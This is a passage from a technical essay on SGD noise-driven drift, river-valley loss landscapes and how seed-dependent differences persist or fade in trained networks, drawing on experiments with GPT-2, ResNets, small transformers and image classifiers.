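Wen and colleagues looked for the valley by training a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights at a constant learning rate and saving it after 20 and 25 billion tokens. The loss was lower on the straight line between the two sets of weights than at either end. When they lowered the learning rate over the last 5 billion tokens, the loss fell smoothly from the first set of weights to the last. We would expect both results if the weights jump between two walls while the learning rate is constant and descend towards the river as it decays. This is good evidence for the walls, but it doesn't show what moves the weights along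 the bottom.

The theorem for SGD assumes a straight river, no noise along it and only small changes in curvature, so it allows little noise-driven drift. Noise adds to the movement caused by the slope if the valley widens downstream, and opposes it if the valley narrows.

Unpredictable tokens may cause both the walls and the noise. Wen and colleagues studied an artificial language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names. At the minimum of the loss, a city's contribution to the sharpness is 1 minus the sum of its squared name probabilities. A city split evenly between two names contributes 0.5, and one where 99 per cent of residents share a name contributes 0.02. The uncertain names create the steep walls, while learning the nearly certain ones corresponds to moving along the river.

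*Through the River* (2025) also uses this picture and relates it to earlier descriptions of ravines and ill-conditioned valleys. In such a valley, the noise never dies out, but a lasting slope can easily outweigh its effect. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the sum of η is about 4,000 times the sum of η².

### Small batches in a single pass

If minibatch noise selects better solutions in single-pass training, a noisier run should produce a better, or at least different, model. Vyas and colleagues tested this by varying the batch size and comparing runs after equal numbers of steps. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m (5 million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10), ConvNeXt-T on ImageNet, and GPT-2 small (a language model with 124 million weights) on the web-text collection C4. The ImageNet runs only imitated a single pass, by repeating the images for ten epochs with random alterations.

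For comparison, other runs trained for many epochs on a small subset of the data, which was 50,000 synthetic images, 128,000 ImageNet images or about 100 million tokens. In these runs, large batches did better at first, but small batches eventually reached a better test loss. In the single pass, large batches stayed ahead at every number of steps. Small batches were still useful there because each step needed less compute, but they didn't lead to a better solution. Each result is an average over at least four runs.

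A large batch might also have led to a different solution that small batches couldn't reach. To check this, Vyas and colleagues trained GPT-2 with a batch of 64 sequences for 2,880 steps, 60 per cent of the run, and then raised the batch size to 512 while keeping the learning rate at 0.0006. The loss dropped quickly and then followed the curve of a run that had used 512 throughout, but with a delay. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m joined the large-batch curve without a delay.

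The optimizers may explain the delay. Under SGD, which trained the ResNet, the average movement down a slope depends on η and not on the batch size. Adam, which trained GPT-2, divides its updates by a larger number when the gradients are noisier, so a small batch also slows the average movement. The GPT-2 run could therefore have been following the same path but had not gotten as far.

Vyas and colleagues then compared the models' predictions on test data using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of predicted probabilities. Soon after a model switched to large batches, its distance from a model trained only with large batches was almost the same as the distance between two large-batch models with different seeds. On CIFAR-5m, the result also held when all the runs started from the same initial weights. They call the route these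 runs share the "golden path" and argue that, in a single pass over the data, noise affects how fast and steadily a run moves along it but not where it leads.

This is the strongest direct evidence against selection by minibatch noise in single-pass training, but the GPT-2 run was short. The squared learning rate summed over its 4,800 steps was only 0.0017, about a thirteenth of the total for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The step count was also just three times 1/η, approximately. According to the slow SDE, runs with and without drift should still be close together after so few steps, if the curvature is moderate on the scale of these weights.

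The ResNet test had a better chance of detecting an effect. It ran for 1,500 steps before the switch, with a batch size of 32 and an effective learning rate of 0.5 after accounting for momentum. The squared effective learning rate, summed over those steps and divided by the batch size, was about 12, more than twice the figure for the ResNet-18 runs with flipped labels. Finding no lasting difference is therefore more informative here, although the constant that converts this figure into drift times is still unknown.

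Vyas and colleagues also proved their golden path result for a quadratic loss, where the average path of SGD is exactly the path of noiseless gradient descent. A quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, which rules out noise-driven drift. The proof therefore doesn't show whether drift occurs in networks whose curvature changes.

Their measure of difference may also miss the kind of selection that Liu and colleagues found. Once a language model predicts the training distribution perfectly, drift changes its internal features but not its predictions on that distribution. As an extreme example, Liu and colleagues built a lookup table of the correct probabilities. Its loss was perfect, but a classifier that used these probabilities scored only 39.7 per cent on one later task, compared with 49.2 per cent for one that used an ordinary transformer's features. Comparing the table's predictions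 with the transformer's on familiar text would have shown almost no difference.

Later results suggest that noise affects single-pass training, but they don't settle whether it selects the final solution. Cattaneo and Shigida found that when a language model is trained on unrepeated text, the batch size changes which Adam settings favour flatter regions. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that keeping the learning rate constant in pretraining improves performance after fine-tuning. Its experiments tried eight fine-tuning rates between 0.0000005 and 0.001 and kept the best one, so a poorly chosen fine-tuning rate is unlikely to explain the result. Compared with a cosine decay to a tenth of the peak, a constant rate makes the sum of squared learning rates about 2.5 times as large. But it also makes the sum of learning rates 1.8 times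 as large, so the benefit may come from the weights moving farther along the floor of the loss valley rather than from noise.

### Extending a finished run

One could test whether a run had finished drifting by continuing it at a constant learning rate and tracking its loss, its sharpness and its behaviour on inputs unlike the training data. If the loss stays level while the sharpness or the behaviour keeps changing in one direction, the run had stopped before the drift finished. The learning rate has to be close to the peak, because at a much lower rate the run would change little whether or not the drift had finished. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, spent its last 50,000 steps at a tenth of its peak rate, and those steps added only as much to the sum of squared learning rates as 500 steps at the peak would have.

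Sharpness can level off well before the weights settle, as it does in the two-weight network, so a level sharpness is not enough to show that they have settled. Test inputs for which the candidate solutions give different answers are more useful, such as bracket strings that separate two rules. Each checkpoint also needs the same short learning-rate decay before it is measured, so that jitter doesn't hide the change.

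Liu and colleagues ran a version of this test on two models, one trained on text from a random grammar and the other on text from a hidden Markov model, a simple random process with unobserved states. After a warm-up, they used SGD at a constant learning rate of 0.001 and kept training after the validation loss had levelled off. During this extra training, the Hessian trace continued to fall, and accuracy on later tasks rose by 1.6 percentage points for the first model and 4.0 for the second.

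It is less certain that the slow drift caused the change. If these runs used the paper's usual batch size of 4,096, the theory predicts that each step moves the weights by η²/(4B), or about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, times the slope of the trace. Over 30,000 steps, lowering the trace by 1 would require a slope of more than 700 per unit of distance. Momentum of 0.9 would reduce the required slope to about 70. Slopes that large are possible in a network with so many weights, but a small remaining slope in the loss could also have moved the weights. Measuring how far the weights moved between checkpoints would help distinguish the two explanations.

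### Halving the rate and quadrupling the steps

A second test uses the fact that noise-driven drift depends on the sum of η². If we halve the learning rate and run for four times as many steps, the drift should take the weights to the same place. Movement down a slope and movement caused by weight decay depend on the sum of η, so they would take the weights twice as far. For SGD at a constant rate, different changes have these effects:

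| Change to the run | Movement from slope or weight decay | Noise-driven drift | Training examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the rate, twice the steps | same | half | twice as many |
| Half the rate, four times the steps | double | same | four times as many |
| Half the rate, a quarter of the batch, same steps | half | same | a quarter as many |
| Half the rate, half the batch, twice the steps | same | same | same |
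| Eight times the batch, same rate and steps | same | an eighth | eight times as many |

The fourth row can't identify the cause of the movement, because both kinds of movement stay the same. The last row is close to what Vyas and colleagues did. Under Adam, changing the batch size also changes √v, which divides each update, so it is safer to vary only the learning rate and the number of steps.

One has to remove the jitter, which is smaller at the lower rate, before comparing the runs. The comparison should also come before the runs settle, because runs that have finished drifting will agree no matter how fast they drifted.

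Arditi and colleagues made this change in their small linear networks to check whether large steps were why their prediction failed. But the runs were long, so the comparison tested where the drift ended, not how its speed depends on η.

For large networks, the closest result is from Gu and colleagues, who found that lowering the learning rate of local SGD didn't reduce test accuracy if training lasted longer. This is consistent with slower drift to an equally good solution, but they didn't hold the sum of η² constant or compare the weights. A full test on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would need about 1.8 million steps and 180 trillion tokens, so it is more realistic to start with small models.

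## How much of the seed's influence is left at the end

If we train the same network many times and change only the seed, the runs reach the equal-loss manifold at different points. Lasting noise then moves them towards the solutions it favours. How much the finished runs still differ depends on how much of the drift they completed, whether the noise favours a single solution, and what we compare.

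### How fast the spread shrinks

In the two-weight network, each step multiplies the imbalance Δ = x² − y² by nearly the same factor in every run. The differences between runs shrink by that factor too, so

final spread in Δ ≈ spread on reaching the manifold × exp(−σ²/B × sum of η²)

Here the spread is the standard deviation of Δ across seeds, and the exponent is minus the number of drift times completed. The two noiseless runs from the first section, which landed at (2.06, 0.49) and (0.83, 1.20), differ in Δ by 4.74. With lasting noise they would converge like this:

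| Drift times completed | Share of the spread left | Gap in Δ between the two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 4.29 |
| 1 | 37% | 1.74 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.03 |

With σ = 0.1, a batch size of 1 and a constant η of 0.01, five drift times take about 5 million steps. A cosine schedule with the same peak η would need about 13 million.

The particular noise a run receives barely changes the speed of this drift, so nearly all of the remaining spread comes from where the runs landed. For the same reason, a run that starts out more unbalanced than another usually stays more unbalanced while both approach balance.

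Differences in sharpness fade sooner. After one drift time, the gap in sharpness between the two runs above has shrunk to 20 per cent of its original size.

### Two cues that always agree in training

Drift in the two-weight network never changes the output. A slightly different network shows what happens when it does. Its output is

u₁²z₁ + u₂²z₂

where z₁ and z₂ are two cues in the input and u₁ and u₂ are the weights. In every training example z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0.5 and the correct output is 1. The perfect solutions are the points where u₁² + ½u₂² = 1. The two terms are the shares that the strong and the weak cue contribute to the answer, and the training data don't determine the split.

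The split matters when the cues disagree. If z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −0.5, a network with an 80/20 split outputs 0.7 and one with a 20/80 split outputs −0.2. If the decision is the sign of the output, the two networks make opposite decisions.

With fresh label noise and a noisy error ρ, one step of SGD gives

new u₁ = (1 − 2ηρz₁) u₁

new u₂ = (1 − 2ηρz₂) u₂

If the cues were equally strong, every step would multiply both weights by the same number, so the ratio u₁/u₂ would keep its initial value regardless of the noise, learning rate or length of training.

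With z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0.5, this is the earlier network whose output was 2a² + b², but with both inputs halved and no weight decay. As before, the terms in ηρ cancel in ln u₁ − 2 ln u₂, which falls by about η²σ² per step. The general drift formula for label noise gives the same rate.

At an 80/20 split, u₁² = 0.8 and u₂² = 0.4, so ln u₁ − 2 ln u₂ is 0.80. At 50/50 it is −0.35. Covering the difference of 1.15 takes 1.15/(η²σ²) steps. For σ = 0.1, that is 1.15 million steps at η = 0.01 and 11,500 at η = 0.1. These figures are too high because jitter raises the average of ρ² above σ². Applying the finite-step correction that Hofmann derived for the two-weight network lowers them to about 1.13 million and 9,600.

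The next table tracks two runs and a large group of seeds whose splits are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent when training reaches the manifold. One drift time here is 1/(η²σ²), or a million steps at η = 0.01.

| Drift times completed | Strong cue's share, from 80% | Strong cue's share, from 20% | Seeds that still follow the strong cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 78% | 17% | 47% |
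| 1 | 55% | 4% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.1% | less than 0.01% | 0.5% |

The gap between the two runs starts at 60 percentage points, is 61 after a tenth of a drift time, and is still 51 after a full drift time. The exponential formula describes Δ, but differences in behaviour can follow a different curve. Here they persist for a while and then disappear quickly.

Early training favours the strong cue. Without noise, ln u₁ − 2 ln u₂ stays constant under gradient flow, so a network that starts with both weights at 0.01 reaches the manifold with 99.5 per cent of its output coming from the strong cue. Even a start at u₁ = 0.005 and u₂ = 0.02 leads to 96 per cent. Seeds with such small initial weights therefore hardly differ when they reach the manifold, since all of them follow the strong cue. Drifting from 99.5 per cent to an even split takes nearly 5 million steps at η = 0.01, so almost any run of ordinary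 length would end with the network still preferring the strong cue, the opposite of what drift favours.

### Why the weak cue wins, and how easily it loses

The drift favours the weak cue because the sharpness on the manifold is four times the strong cue's share plus twice the weak cue's share. Sharpness is therefore lowest when the model uses only the weak cue. This follows from the squared weights and is not evidence about cues in general.

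If the network used plain weights, w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, it would not drift, just as the earlier linear model with three weights did not, and the seed's influence would be permanent. If it used ¼u₁² instead of u₁², it could represent the same functions, but the first cue would act like a cue of strength 0.25, and the drift would favour the first cue. If it used cubes instead of squares, the flattest solution would be a mixture in which the strong cue contributes 20 per cent and the weak cue 80 per cent.

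The example also depends on the cues agreeing in every training example. Suppose the weak cue has the wrong sign and the strong cue is right in a fraction p of the examples. When the two cues contribute equally to the output, these examples raise ln u₁ − 2 ln u₂ by 4ηp per step on average, while noise lowers it by η²σ². The two effects cancel when p = ησ²/4. For η = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, this is one example in 40,000. If conflicts are more frequent than that, the strong cue contributes more than half of the output however long training lasts. Pairs of cues that agree more reliably than this must be rare in real data, unless the data set is small.

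### Differences that remain when the drift has finished

Noise can favour more than one solution, such as (1, 1) and (−1, −1) on the two branches of the hyperbola. Arditi and colleagues show that the equal-loss manifold in their matrix version also has two separate pieces, one where the determinant of the first matrix, A, is positive and one where it is negative. On any path between them, A would have to pass through a matrix with no inverse, and the weights of the second matrix would grow without limit on the way. We can't always predict which piece a run will reach from the sign of A's initial determinant, because that sign can change before the run reaches the manifold.

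The second reason is that the noise may not distinguish between some solutions. In the experiment with 16 inputs, equal noise made A nearly orthogonal, but the seed determined which orthogonal matrix it approached. A is a 16 × 16 matrix with 256 entries, and the noise determines AᵀA, which has 136 independent entries. The remaining 120 dimensions are rotations of the hidden signal, which all have the same sharpness.

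The final matrices therefore still depended on the initial weights after 800 drift times. When Arditi and colleagues varied the size of the initial weights, small weights led to matrices whose eigenvalues lay on an arc in the right half of the unit circle, while larger ones spread the eigenvalues around more of the circle.

Weight decay removed most of this freedom. All runs on the positive piece moved towards the identity matrix. On the negative piece, which some runs reached from large initial weights, weight decay favours a reflection, with one eigenvalue at −1 and the others at +1. But it penalises reflections in all directions equally, so the seed still determines the direction.

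Noise along the manifold is a third source of differences, and unlike the others it creates new ones during training. In the straight valley with h = 1 + u² and isotropic noise of variance q, the drift near the flattest point shrinks u by about η²qu/2 per step, while random wandering adds η²q to its variance. The two effects balance when the variance of u across seeds is about 1, so even runs that all started at the flattest point would spread out until they reached that variance. A lower learning rate slows the spreading but doesn't change the final variance.

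This can happen even in directions that neither the loss nor the noise favors. Arditi and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Pashakhanloo and Koulakov trained a two-layer linear network on the identity task without label noise but with a penalty on large weights. Drawing one input at a time made the weights fluctuate around the manifold, and these fluctuations made them drift slowly and randomly among rotated versions of the same solution. The drift vanished when the penalty was zero.

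A short decay of the learning rate removes most of the jitter, but it can't undo wandering along the manifold, because the loss has no slope there to pull the weights back.

### Different weights, same outputs

Whether the remaining differences matter depends on what the network is for. In the identity task, networks trained from different seeds can differ in all 120 rotation dimensions and still give the same outputs, even on inputs unlike the training data. Their hidden signals differ, though, so a tool that reads one network's hidden layer wouldn't work on another without adjustment.

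Further training can also reveal differences that don't show in the outputs. Near the hyperbola, a training step on a given error changes the two-weight network's output in proportion to the network's sharpness, x² + y². If the target output then changes slightly, each step initially changes the output of a copy at (10, 0.1) about 50 times as much as that of a copy at (1, 1).

Comparing weights can therefore exaggerate the seed's influence, while comparing outputs on familiar data can fail to reveal it, as would happen in the network with two cues. The most informative experiments compare the outputs of networks trained from many seeds, at several points in training, on shifted data (inputs that differ systematically from the training data).

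### Fine-tuning from identical weights

Few experiments measure how much of the seed's influence is left after longer training, and none of them isolates noise-driven drift. Longer training also changes the loss, the total weight decay and the number of times the network is trained on each example, and any of these can make runs with different seeds more alike or less alike.

The clearest recent case comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned part of a speech model with 2 billion weights on 460 hours of read English. They trained with six seeds, each for one pass over the data (about 4,100 steps) at a peak learning rate of 0.0001. On held-out recordings from the same source, the six runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they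 differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run that did best on the first set did worst on this one.

Ginjala and colleagues then reran four of the seeds with three passes instead of one. The error rate on familiar recordings stayed the same, but results on shifted data varied more between seeds. The spread grew by a factor of 1.20 for a measure of how unequally the model performed across ethnic groups, and by a factor of 1.68 for a similar measure across accents.

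This growth in spread is consistent with the exponential formula, because the formula describes runs that start apart. These runs all started from exactly the same weights and differed only in data order, dropout and small rounding effects, so their spread had to grow from zero. Pure random wandering would make it grow by a factor of √3 (about 1.73) when training is three times as long. Both measured factors are below that, but a standard deviation estimated from four runs is uncertain by about 40 per cent, so they can't show whether anything was limiting the spread.

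The runs were also much shorter than the timescale of drift, 1/η², which is 100 million steps at the peak learning rate. Even the longer runs had only about 12,000 steps. More data had a larger effect than more passes. With 960 hours of more varied speech, the seeds differed less on most measures.

Two other fine-tuning studies tracked the spread between seeds during training, and neither found a steady decline. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained a language model with 14 billion weights on worked solutions to mathematics problems, using three seeds. On a test of instruction-following, a skill the training didn't target, the standard deviation between seeds was 2.6 points after 10 steps, 0.5 after 20, 2.2 after 40 and 1.6 after 160. With three seeds, much of this variation could be chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) used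 five seeds and measured how readily the fine-tuned models gave harmful answers. In the most extreme case, four epochs of training on the same data gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

### Small transformers that settle on different rules

Experiments with small transformers can run much longer and test exactly which rule a model follows. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained models to tell whether the sum of five whole numbers is odd or even. In 90 per cent of the training examples, the largest number alone gave the right answer. They trained 30 seeds for 15,000 epochs, about 60,000 steps, and tested them on examples where this shortcut always fails.

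Of 30 models with two layers and two attention heads, each trained from a different seed, 23 answered every test example correctly at some point. When the weight decay was raised from 0.1 to 0.4, 21 did, but 15 of those later went back to something close to the shortcut. For those 15 seeds, whether we see the correct rule or the shortcut depends on when training stops. This is hard to reconcile with a steady approach to one favoured solution.

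If the learning rate stayed at 0.001, the runs lasted about 6 decay times with the weaker weight decay and 24 with the stronger one, and runs with different seeds still differed. However, the rules didn't fit the training data equally well. A model that relies on the shortcut gets the 10 per cent of training examples where the shortcut fails wrong, unless it memorizes them, so its gradient doesn't vanish. Chou and Hoang attribute the escape from the shortcut to the gradients from these examples. Their results therefore concern how runs get past obstacles in the loss, and provide little evidence about drift along an equal-loss manifold.

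Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained transformers to turn statements into questions by moving a verb such as "does" to the front. A model can move the first such verb in the sentence or the one in the main clause. Both rules give the right answer for every training question, but they differ on a statement such as "The dog that doesn't bark does bite".

The experiment trained 50 seeds on each data mix for 300,000 steps and tested them every 2,000 steps. Every seed scored 100 per cent on familiar questions. On the questions that separate the two rules, the seeds with stable accuracy ended at either 0 or 100 per cent. The others kept swinging between the rules while their accuracy on familiar questions stayed steady. With mixed training data, more seeds were unstable, and the stable ones were divided between the two rules.

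The outcome depended strongly on how many sentence structures appeared in the statements that the models also practised copying. With fewer than about 5, the models memorized the structures. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more it reliably settled on one rule. Qin and colleagues didn't vary the noise, so the experiment can't show what moved the unstable runs. However, a swing within a few thousand steps is very fast compared with 1/η², which was 100 million steps at the peak learning rate, and drift towards a single solution wouldn't keep reversing direction.

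The bracket models of Li and colleagues also changed their rule late. Some one-layer models trained without weight decay had already reached 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings when they went through a phase of judging unfamiliar strings by the first symbol. They switched to counting brackets only later. Stopping training when accuracy on familiar strings levelled off would have preserved a rule that further training replaced.

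### Pretraining: apart, then slowly together

*PolyPythias* (2025) provides language models pretrained from ten seeds at each of five sizes. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) used five of the ten seeds, for models with 14 million to 410 million weights, and compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds.

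Models trained from different seeds became more similar between steps 16 and 256, while they were learning how common each token is. They moved sharply apart between steps 256 and 2,000, as they began to use context, then slowly converged again. The larger models converged faster, while the smallest hardly converged and ended about as far apart as they started. On rare tokens, the models ended further apart than they started.

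The slow convergence after step 2,000 fits two explanations. The simpler one is that the loss was still falling, and models that all get closer to the true probabilities must eventually get closer to one another. This applies most directly to ordinary text and grammar tests, and Fehlauer and colleagues measured similarity on both. The other is that drift was removing the seed's influence. Separating the two would require comparing seeds after the loss had levelled off, or on questions that the training text doesn't settle.

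### Image classifiers: equal accuracy, different mistakes

The largest experiment on run length is in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023), which trained a 9-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times each for 4, 16 and 64 epochs. With so many runs, Jordan could separate real differences in accuracy from luck with the particular 10,000 test images. The standard deviation of true accuracy across runs fell from 0.52 percentage points after 4 epochs to 0.033 after 64.

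If drift alone had caused this and the accuracy had followed the exponential formula, the longer runs would have completed about 2.8 more drift times. But the longer runs also fitted the data better and had 16 times as much total weight decay. A later result makes drift look even less likely to be the main cause. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) reached a similarly low spread in at most 20 epochs with a faster training method, and concluded that the spread depends more on how quickly a run converges than on how long it lasts.

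Jordan's test of the learning rate also suggests that unfinished drift isn't what kept the seeds apart. If it were, doubling the rate from 0.5 to 1.0 in 64-epoch runs should have brought the seeds closer together, because it quadruples the accumulated squared learning rate. Instead, the variance of the true accuracy rose about fivefold.

Even after 64 epochs, networks trained from different seeds made different mistakes, though they were right about 94.4 per cent of the time. One test picture was classified correctly by 36 per cent of the networks and another by 61 per cent, and whether a network got one right was almost independent of whether it got the other right. Jordan proves that two runs disagree about as often as a single run is wrong, provided the share of networks that choose a class matches how often that class is correct. This condition holds approximately in practice, so two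 of these networks would disagree on roughly 5 or 6 pictures in 100, even though their accuracies differed by only a few hundredths of a percentage point.

Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet for 100 epochs each, and they again differed more on shifted data. The standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. All the runs had the same length, so we can't tell from them whether further training would have reduced the spread on sketches.
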